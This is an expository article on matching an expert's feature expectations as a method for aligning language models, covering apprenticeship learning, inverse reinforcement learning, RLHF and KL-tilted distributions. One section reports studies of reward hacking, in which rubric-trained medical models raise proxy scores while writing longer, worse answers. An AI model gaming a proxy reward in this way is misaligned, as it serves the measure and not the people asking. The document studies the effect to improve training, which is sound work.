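# Matching an expert's feature expectations in language model alignment

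## What does it mean to match an expert instead of maximizing a reward?

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of an expert performing it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, a number that scores behavior, and the system changes what it does to raise that number. For many tasks, nobody can write down a good reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed against following distance, lane position, the nearness of pedestrians and so on, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could say how much weight each factor should get. Their learner instead tries to match the expert's averages on measurements such as how often the car is in the middle lane or hits another car. If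 the unknown reward is a weighted sum of those measurements, a learner that matches the expert's averages gets the same average reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

Language models raise the same difficulty. A good reply to a worried parent is correct and complete but also short, and nobody knows how much of one quality to give up for another. Developers mostly deal with this by training a model to copy demonstrations or to maximize a score. Matching the expert's averages is somewhere between the two.

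### Describing answers with numbers

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose a model answers medical questions, and a parent writes that a baby has a fever. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible reply to any prompt. The *expert* is the source of the example answers, perhaps a physician or a stronger model. A *demonstration* is one prompt together with the expert's response. A *rollout* is text that the model generates itself.

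A *feature map*, written φ, turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers. Here the list has two entries, "helpful" and "brief". "Helpful" is 1 if the reply tells the parent what to do, and "brief" is 1 if the reply is under 150 words. Each is otherwise 0. A short reply that explains when to call a doctor scores (1, 1). A two-page reply with the same advice scores (1, 0).

The *feature expectation* μ of a policy π is the average of φ over the prompts x and the responses y that the policy produces:

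μ(π) = E[φ(x, y)]

If eight replies in ten are helpful and six in ten are brief, the feature expectation μ is (0.8, 0.6). Statisticians call the expected value of any function of behavior a *moment*, so a feature expectation is a list of moments. *Moment matching* means training a model until its moments equal the expert's. The trainer estimates the expert's moments from demonstrations and the model's from rollouts.

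Suppose the reward is linear in the features, r = w₁ × helpful + w₂ × brief, with weights w. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so a policy's average reward is w · μ(π). Abbeel and Ng built their method on this identity. It lets a learner equal the expert's average reward without learning the weights, and their algorithm does not necessarily recover them.

### Two ways to see a language model as a policy

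In the *token-level* view, each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action, and the state is all the text so far. *From r to Q* (2024) defines the next state as that text with the new token added to the end. The same state and token therefore always lead to the same next state, unlike on a highway, where other cars can move unpredictably. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that this makes text a simpler environment than the ones in which researchers usually analyze imitation. The environment is also tree-shaped, since two different beginnings never lead to the same state. The *horizon*, or number of steps in an episode, is the number of tokens in the response.

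In the *response-level* view, the whole response is a single action, the prompt is the only state, and the episode ends after one step. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, define the two views side by side. A single formula connects them, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

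*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) notes that the response-level and token-level formulations are statistically identical if the whole response is treated as a composite action. They are difficult for different reasons, though. The response-level view involves a single choice among an enormous number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues give for Llama 3, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The token-level view has a manageable number of options at each step, but it requires many decisions, and an early mistake alters every state that follows. Features like "brief" describe a finished reply, so they fit the response-level view most naturally. In the token-level view, the same feature is a score given at the last token.

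### What the standard methods optimize

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to give high likelihood to the demonstrations, token by token. Zeng and colleagues show that this has the same solution as minimizing the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, from the expert's distribution to the model's. SFT therefore trains the model to match everything about the expert, including wording as well as advice. It needs no reward or rollouts.

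*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People say which of two responses they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a reference model, usually the one that came out of SFT. The second term, the KL penalty, charges the policy for moving away from the reference, and β sets the price.

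*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a check. In the setting of Liu and colleagues, a response earns 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. For code, the check can be a set of tests that the program must pass. The method works very well in mathematics and programming. It is less useful for the parent with the feverish baby, whose question has no final answer to compare with a key. Even where a check exists, it measures only some qualities of a response. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained only with rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its text, and Zeng and colleagues describe how later training stages had to fix this.

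### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

A learned reward is a proxy for what people want. *Reward overoptimization* means raising the proxy's score past the point where real quality starts to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) strictly defines it as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it takes many human judgments, so they replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling,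 which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty's coefficient). Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Adding a KL penalty did not increase the gold reward at a given d. In their setup it acted like stopping early, though they warned that this finding might depend on training settings.

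More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper bound on the true gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward closely followed √log M, which grows by only about 40 percent over that 500-fold range. For their smallest proxy model, log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

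A proxy that predicts preferences well can still produce a bad policy when it is optimized. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two occur 49 percent of the time each, and the better of them gets the higher reward, so the reward looks sound on ordinary text. The third occurs 2 percent of the time and is the least acceptable, but a spurious part of the reward gives it the top score, so optimization moves probability onto it. In language models, the result tends to be repetitive, long-winded or exaggerated prose, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

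Medical answers provide a real example to set beside the constructed one. Where no automatic check exists, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time, and add up the points. This sum is a linear reward in which each criterion is a feature and its points are the weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on such a reward. The model's score on rubrics of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. Given the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not get lost in verbose text. A language model graded both measures, which is a weakness,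 but two judge models that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already found the same reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their medical run, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, conciseness fell by almost three, and factual correctness also fell. They suspect that the rubric was missing features. About 90 percent of its weight rewarded the presence of something, and very little penalized error or padding. *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports results consistent with this explanation. Using a judge that could subtract credit for incorrect content led to lower training rewards, shorter answers and better results on medical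 benchmarks.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. Making answers 42 percent shorter hardly helped (27.1 on the physicians' criteria). Keeping the wording of every criterion but rewarding each group only when all its criteria were met raised the score to 34.9. So a brevity feature alone would not have fixed this model. SFT on demonstrations from the same data collection reached 66.3, above the untrained model, and also raised the rubric score. However, it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 2.6 for the reward-trained model.

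### Four aims that are easy to confuse

A trainer with an expert and a reward could pursue any of four goals: maximize the reward, match the expert's average reward, match the expert's average features, or match the expert's whole distribution of responses. Another constructed example shows how these goals differ. The parent's question has four possible replies: A is helpful and brief, B is helpful and long, C is unhelpful and brief, and D is unhelpful and long. The true reward gives 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for brevity. A faulty reward gives 0.9 for helpfulness and subtracts 0.1 for brevity, as might happen when a judge gives long replies slightly more credit.

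| Policy | A | B | C | D | μ (helpful, brief) | True reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Same features as the expert | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Same true reward as the expert | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Maximizes the true reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
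| Maximizes the faulty reward | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.50 | 0.90 |

When the true reward is known, maximizing it is the best plan. It yields a reward of 1.00, compared with the expert's 0.70. Maximizing the faulty reward yields a true reward of 0.50, less than the expert's, while the measured score rises to 0.90. Matching the expert gives up the possible gain in the first case to avoid the loss in the second.

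A policy that reproduces the expert's distribution has the expert's average for every feature. A policy with the expert's average features has the expert's average reward under any weights on those features, which is why the first two rows have equal entries for both rewards. The reverse is not true in either case. The second policy has the expert's average features but never gives reply D, which the expert gives a tenth of the time. The third policy gets the same true reward as the expert by being more helpful and less brief, but it gets a different faulty reward.

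A policy that equals the expert's average reward maximizes that reward only if the expert is already optimal, and this expert is not. Equaling the expert's average reward is also a weak safeguard when the reward is wrong. For example, a policy that is never brief and is helpful 73 percent of the time scores 0.66 on the faulty reward, the same as the expert, but 0.37 on the true one.

All of this relies on the reward being linear in the features. Suppose that only a reply that is both helpful and brief is any use to the parent, so reply A is worth 1 and the others 0. The expert now earns 0.50, while the policy with the same feature averages earns 0.40. Adding a third feature, the product of the first two, solves this because it equals 1 only for reply A. The grouped medical criteria are products of this kind. Matching all three averages determines the probabilities of all four replies, so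 feature matching becomes distribution matching. Doing the same for the 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens would require nearly that many averages, so with real text a trainer has to choose which ones to match.

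## How does apprenticeship learning match features, and what does it guarantee?

A trainer who does not know the expert's reward can try to infer it from the expert's behavior and then maximize it. Researchers call this inference *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the full set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal, and this set is large.

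If the reward is zero in every state, no action is better than any other, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A constant reward has the same effect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture by Oh on Ng and Russell's work, derives the general condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any state leads, on average, to next states of higher value, where a state's value is the total reward the policy collects from there on. Many informative rewards also meet this condition. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that if some reward makes the policy strictly better than the alternatives, then infinitely many rewards make it optimal, even if rescaled copies count as one.

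Suppose the expert always answers the parent with a reply that is both helpful and brief. Weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on brevity explain this behavior, but so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and we can't tell from the demonstrations which are right. This matters if a later question allows only a long, helpful reply or a short, unhelpful one, because the long reply scores higher under the first weights and the short reply scores higher under the second.

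Ng and Russell used heuristics to choose among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior. According to *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they looked for a reward that is zero in most states and puts the widest gap between the expert's action and the next-best one. This yields a usable reward but doesn't guarantee that it is the expert's. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still calls the problem "inherently ill-posed."

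### Close features give close rewards

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by trying to equal the expert's reward instead of identifying it. Their guarantee puts limits on the linear reward w · φ: each of the k features lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The expert does not have to be optimal. Because driving takes many steps, their feature expectation is a running total in which later steps count for less:

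μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the policy visits, and the discount factor γ is below 1. No feature's total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If the episode is a single response, the sum has one term and μ is the plain average from the medical example.

Now suppose that a policy's feature expectation is within ε of the expert's, μ_E. The guarantee takes two lines to prove:

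|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖ ‖₂ means the ordinary length of a vector. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because a vector whose absolute entries add up to at most 1 has length at most 1. For instance, if the expert's features are (0.8, 0.6) and the learner's are (0.77, 0.56), the distance between them is 0.05. With weights of 0.5 each, the learner earns 0.665 and the expert 0.70, and no permitted weights produce a gap larger than 0.05.

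Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, show that the bound is tight when w can be any vector of length at most 1. The largest gap in reward then equals the distance between the feature expectations, because w can point in the direction of their difference. A trainer who wants to stay within ε of the expert's reward under all such weights therefore has to match the expert's feature expectations to within ε.

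### The projection algorithm

Matching the features may require more than one policy. A *mixed policy* draws one policy from a list at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. Its feature expectation is the weighted average of theirs, so mixing can reach any point between them. The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms, the projection method, builds such a mixture:

1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectation and call that point μ̄.
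2. Set the weights to the remaining gap, w = μ_E − μ̄. If the gap is no longer than ε, stop.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w · φ, and compute its feature expectation μ.
4. Draw a line through μ̄ and μ, move μ̄ to the point on it nearest to μ_E, and return to step 2.

The final μ̄ is a weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies the algorithm found, and mixing those policies with the same weights gives feature expectations of μ̄.

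Here is a constructed run. Policy A writes long, useful replies and has features (0.9, 0.1) for helpfulness and brevity. Policy B writes short replies that seldom help and has features (0.2, 0.8). The expert's features are (0.55, 0.45), and for simplicity A and B are the only policies available. Starting from A, the gap is (−0.35, 0.35), so the first reward penalizes helpfulness and pays for brevity. A scores −0.28 on it and B scores 0.21, so reinforcement learning returns B. The point nearest the expert on the line from A to B is the midpoint:

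½ × (0.9, 0.1) + ½ × (0.2, 0.8) = (0.55, 0.45)

The method stops after one round, when the policy's feature expectations exactly match the expert's. It never learned what the expert wanted. The only reward it used would describe a good medical answer very poorly, because its weights only indicate which way to move the policy's feature expectations.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on AI alignment, interprets the weights as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. This interpretation fits Abbeel and Ng's other algorithm, the max-margin method, especially well. It chooses the weights under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the widest margin, the same calculation a support vector machine uses to separate two groups of points.

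Neither policy in the example resembles the expert, and the mixture may not either. Suppose that 45 percent of the expert's replies are both helpful and brief, 10 percent are helpful and long, and 45 percent are neither helpful nor brief, which gives the required averages. In the mixture, at most 15 percent of replies can be both helpful and brief, because A is rarely brief and B is rarely helpful. If each feature has a weight of 0.5, the expert and the mixture both have an average reward of 0.5. But 90 percent of the expert's replies get a reward of either 1 or 0, while at least 70 percent of the mixture's get exactly 0.5. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) sets the stricter goal of matching the distribution of an expert's total reward, and sketches a version for rewards that are linear in known features.

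Abbeel and Ng also suggested that the designer could test the policies and keep one instead of mixing them. For any permitted weights, at least one policy on the list earns no less than the expert's reward minus ε. In the example, that policy would be A for someone who cares mostly about helpfulness and B for someone who cares mostly about brevity. With k features, the designer needs to inspect at most k + 1 policies.

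A trainer who prefers the mixture can still deploy it as one model. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) restates a theorem by Syed, Bowling and Schapire that converts a mixed policy into a single randomized policy with the same feature expectation. In each state, the new policy averages the old policies' action probabilities, giving more weight to those that visit the state more often. Applied to text (a derivation, not a published result), this gives a language model whose next-token probabilities average those of A and B, weighted by how likely each was to have written the text so far. After three long paragraphs, its predictions would be almost the same as A's.

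Many other policies can match the same averages, and choosing among them takes a further principle.

### How many rounds and how many demonstrations?

Each round of the projection method brings μ̄ closer to the expert. The policy from step 3 is the best one for the reward w · φ, so it scores at least as well on that reward as the expert does. Its features therefore lie at least as far along the direction w as the expert's, and the line toward them must pass nearer to μ_E than the current μ̄. As long as the gap exceeds ε, Abbeel and Ng's proof shrinks it every round by at least the factor

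√(k / (k + (1 − γ)²ε²))

The gap starts at no more than √k/(1 − γ), so both algorithms finish after at most

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) )

rounds, where O( ) hides a constant. The trainer also has to estimate μ_E from a limited number of demonstrations. To come within ε of the expert's reward with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles this requirement, and halving the permitted error quadruples it. The number of states appears in neither formula, which is the attraction for anyone with an enormous state space and a short list of features.

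The bounds count rounds and demonstrations, though, not the work inside a round. Step 3 is a complete reinforcement learning problem, and the formulas above assume an exact solution. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) analyzes approximate solutions. In its bound, which holds for both ordinary and quantum computers, ε² − ε_RL replaces ε² in the main denominator, where ε_RL is the error of the reinforcement learning step. That error must therefore be smaller than ε², so matching features to within 0.1 requires a reinforcement learning solution with an error below 0.01.

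### Gridworld and driving

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where each move had a 30 percent chance of going in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 regions and used one feature per region to record whether the agent was there. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward, unknown to the learner. The learner needed only a few demonstrations from an optimal expert to approach the expert's performance.

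Abbeel and Ng compared apprenticeship learning with three simpler methods. One copied the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert and moved randomly elsewhere, and it needed far more demonstrations. The other two used a single rule for each region, either always taking the expert's most common action there or choosing actions as often as the expert did. They never performed as well because these rules were too crude. The comparison favors apprenticeship learning because the learner already knew how the grid worked, and because Abbeel and Ng scored it by the best policy on its list, which someone who didn't know the true reward could not have identified for certain.

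The second experiment was a simulated highway on which the learner's car traveled at 25 meters per second, faster than every other car. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, the researchers inspected the resulting policies and picked one for each style.

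The chosen policies reproduced every style recognizably. The careful driver and the learner both spent 60 percent of the time in the right lane, with almost no collisions. The match was looser for the driver who aimed at other cars. That driver's collision feature averaged 0.117 and the learner's 0.133, but the driver was in the middle lane 47 percent of the time and the learner only 32 percent. The experiment had no true reward, so nobody could check the performance guarantee. Two minutes of driving is also far less data than the theory calls for. With 15 features, a permitted error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. That number is sufficient even in the worst case, and is evidently very cautious.

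### Playing against the unknown weights

The learner in the driving simulator copied dangerous driving as readily as careful driving. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, saw this as a weakness in the guarantee, because matching features keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's even when the expert performs badly.

They recast the problem as a game between the learner, who chooses a mixed policy ψ, and an opponent, who chooses the weights so as to make the learner look as bad as possible next to the expert. The opponent's weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1. If both play perfectly, the outcome is

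v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E]

The game's value, v*, is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. The learner can then choose the best policy for those weights, which earns at least as much as the expert. Syed and Schapire's algorithm guarantees the learner the expert's reward plus v*, minus a small error.

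Requiring nonnegative weights means the designer must know whether more of each feature is good or bad. A bad feature can be flipped, for example by counting avoided collisions instead of collisions. In the constructed medical example, the expert averaged 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.6 on brevity, and a policy that always gave a helpful, brief reply scored 1.0 on both. The opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on helpfulness, where the learner's lead is smallest. The learner still beats the expert by 0.2, whereas it would gain nothing by matching the expert's averages.

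If the signs are unknown, Syed and Schapire advise including each feature twice, once as it is and once negated. The advantage then disappears, because any difference from the expert counts against the learner under either the feature or its negation. So v* is zero, and the learner's best strategy is to match the expert. Feature matching is therefore the cautious strategy for someone who doesn't know whether more or less of a feature is better.

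To play the game, the learner starts with equal weights on all features and repeats three steps. It finds the best policy for the current weights, compares that policy's features with the expert's, and multiplies each weight by a factor, which is smaller the more the policy exceeds the expert on that feature. Rescaling the weights then shifts weight toward the features on which the learner lags. In a constructed one-step case with the expert at (0.8, 0.6) and the first policy at (1.0, 0.4), the first round of a 22-round run would raise brevity's weight from 0.500 to about 0.506. After the last round, the learner mixes the policies from all rounds in equal parts.

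The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the projection method. The number of demonstrations needed also depends less on k. Abbeel and Ng's proof bounds the length of the whole error vector, which can be √k times its largest entry, so the proof requires a more precise estimate of each feature as features are added. But if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the error in reward cannot exceed the largest error in any one feature. After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believed that this analysis also applies to the projection method.

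The difference is large for long feature lists. The table shows the results of both formulas, using the permitted error and chance of failure from the driving calculation and assuming no other sources of error.

| Number of features | Demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng | Demonstrations, Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 7,900 |
| 15 | 19,200 | 11,500 |
| 64 | 100,500 | 14,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,119,000 | 19,100 |

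Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in their own driving simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and hit 1.1 cars per second. The projection method matched both the speed and the collision rate, while the game-playing learner drove just as fast but hit only 0.5 cars per second. A second expert drove slowly, aimed at other cars and left the road whenever possible. The projection method copied all three behaviors, but the game-playing learner drove at medium speed, hit no cars and stayed on the road.

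They also ran a version with no expert, which looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward. It too drove at medium speed without accidents, so the designer's knowledge that speed is good and collisions are bad was enough to produce safe driving without the bad expert's demonstrations. This approach is useful when the designer is certain whether more of each feature is good or bad. But a quality like brevity is good only up to a point, and a learner that assumes more is better could move away from a sensible expert in the wrong direction.

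### A faster route to the same point

Zahavy and colleagues returned to the original goal of matching and found that the projection method was a known algorithm from another field. They considered the set of all feature expectations that some mixed policy can achieve. This set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners come from deterministic policies. Apprenticeship learning then amounts to finding the point x in the polytope that minimizes

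h(x) = ½ ‖x − μ_E‖²

The direction of steepest descent from x is μ_E − x, which is the weight vector in step 2 of the projection method. Optimizers often take a step in that direction and then project the result back into the permitted set, but that projection is infeasible here because the number of deterministic policies is exponential in the number of states. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956, avoids the projection by finding the corner furthest along the descent direction and moving part of the way toward it. Here, finding that corner means solving a reinforcement learning problem with reward w · φ, which is step 3. Zahavy and colleagues note that the projection method is therefore a projection-free algorithm, despite its name.

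This identification immediately improves the bound. The standard analysis of Frank-Wolfe gives O(k/((1 − γ)²ε²)) rounds, without Abbeel and Ng's logarithm. Ten times the accuracy still costs a hundred times as many rounds, partly because policies that entered the mixture early and turned out to be unhelpful lose their share only gradually. Zahavy and colleagues therefore added *away steps*. In each round, the learner checks whether it would do better to take weight off a bad policy than to add a new one. With this change, the error after t rounds satisfies

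h(x_t) ≤ h(x₁) × exp(−ρt), where ρ = (1 − γ)²C²/(8k)

so the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), and each further tenfold gain in accuracy costs the same number of rounds. The methods based on Syed and Schapire's game cannot do better than 1/ε². The catch is C, a distance between faces of the polytope that depends on the environment and the features. If C is tiny, the "fast" rate can be slow in practice, and computing it would require knowing the polytope's shape.

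All these rates assume that the trainer can compute the learner's feature expectation exactly. For cases where it must be estimated from rollouts, Zahavy and colleagues give a version of plain Frank-Wolfe that needs the same number of rounds, but the number of rollouts per round grows with the square of the round number. They tested the away steps with estimated features and approximate reinforcement learning on a 5-by-5 grid and a small driving simulator, averaging ten runs of each. In both, away steps came closer to the expert's features than the original method did, and the advantage grew with more computation for the rollouts and the reinforcement learning.

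## Many policies match the expert, so which one should be chosen?

The projection method stops at the first mixture whose feature expectations are close enough to the expert's, and a different starting policy can lead to a different mixture. In the medical example with four possible replies, the expert averaged 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.6 on brevity. A policy matches both averages if it gives reply A (helpful and brief) with probability a, B (helpful and long) with probability 0.8 − a, C (unhelpful and brief) with probability 0.6 − a, and D (neither) with probability a − 0.4, where a can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is the same for all of these policies.

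In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the matching distribution with the highest *entropy*, −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. They reason that any other choice would favor some behaviors over others in ways that the features don't imply. In the example, entropy is highest at a = 0.48, which gives the four replies probabilities of 48, 32, 12 and 8 percent. Helpfulness and brevity are then independent (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48), because the two averages contain no information about whether the qualities go together. The expert's actual probabilities were 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent, so the guess is close here. But an expert at either end of the range would have had the same averages, and the guess would have been worse.

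The highest-entropy distribution always has the form

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a whole path of behavior, f(ζ) is its features, θ is a list of weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward θ · f are equally likely, and paths with higher reward are exponentially more likely. The weights in the example are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for helpfulness and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for brevity. So the method picks a reward as well as a policy, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents entropy as a way to break ties between rewards. It can do this because the expert sometimes gives worse replies, and how often this happens reveals how much each quality matters. That inference is only as good as the assumption that real experts make mistakes in this exponential pattern.

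Ziebart and colleagues find the weights by maximum likelihood, which for this family of distributions is equivalent to matching the expert's average features. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's average features minus the model's, so training raises the weight of any feature that appears too rarely in the model's behavior and stops when the averages are equal.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. Each route had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips held out of training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 percent, and the best competing inverse reinforcement learning method gave 77.7 percent. The model's lead over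 that method is small but statistically significant.

A road network is deterministic, since a given turn always leads to the same street. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation for environments with random transitions. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that their algorithm miscalculates the feature expectations in some of them. This problem doesn't arise for text, which is also deterministic.

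### Staying close to a base model

Maximum entropy on its own works poorly for text because it makes all strings with the same features equally likely, and almost all strings are gibberish. A trainer usually has a base model q that writes fluently, so a better choice is the distribution closest to q among those that match the expert's feature expectations. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, define closeness by KL divergence. If q is uniform, their rule reduces to maximum entropy.

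The problem is to minimize KL(p ‖ q) subject to E[φ] = m, where m is the list of target averages. For a single prompt, give the target a multiplier λ and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 a multiplier ν:

L = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) − λ · (Σ p(y)φ(y) − m) − ν(Σ p(y) − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero gives

log(p(y)/q(y)) + 1 − λ · φ(y) − ν = 0

and therefore

p(y) = q(y) exp(λ · φ(y)) / Z

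This is an *exponential tilt* of q. Because KL divergence is convex in p, the solution is the minimum, and λ is chosen so that the averages equal m. If the targets are averages over many prompts, as in the definition of μ, the same λ applies to every prompt. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) derive the same form in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* for their energy-based fine-tuning under a KL penalty, but with separate weights for each prompt.

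Khalifa and colleagues also use a classical identity. For every distribution c that meets the targets,

KL(c ‖ q) = KL(c ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q)

It holds because log(p/q) equals λ · φ − log Z, which has the same average under c as under p. The expert is one such c when the targets are the expert's own averages. The tilt is therefore closer to the expert than the base model was, by exactly KL(p ‖ q), whatever else the expert does. The remaining distance, KL(c ‖ p), measures what the features miss.

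Here is a constructed example. A model has three possible responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and gives them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its average reward is 0.5. The expert's average is 1.0. Write t for exp(λ). The tilted weights are 0.6, 0.3t and 0.1t², and the average is 1.0 when

0.3t + 0.2t² = 0.6 + 0.3t + 0.1t²

This gives t² = 6, so exp(λ) = √6 ≈ 2.45 and λ ≈ 0.90. After normalization, the probabilities are about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. Their KL divergence from the base model is 0.236. Two other policies also average 1.0 but have larger divergences. Giving each response a third of the time has a divergence of 0.241, and always giving the middle response has a divergence of 1.20.

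### RLHF solves the same problem with the multiplier fixed

RLHF maximizes E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ q), where q is the reference model. The same steps with Lagrange multipliers lead to

π*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an identity that makes the result easy to check:

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ q) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilt is the unique best policy.

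The two problems have the same solution when λ · φ = r/β. For a single reward, this means β = 1/λ, and in the example β ≈ 1.12. As Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, the trainer picks β in advance in RLHF, while in moment matching the trainer picks the averages and solves for λ. RLHF is therefore moment matching with a fixed multiplier, and the trainer accepts whatever average reward results. Matching instead adjusts β until the average reaches the target. The table continues the example for several values of β.

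| β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (base model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1.12 (matches the expert) | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
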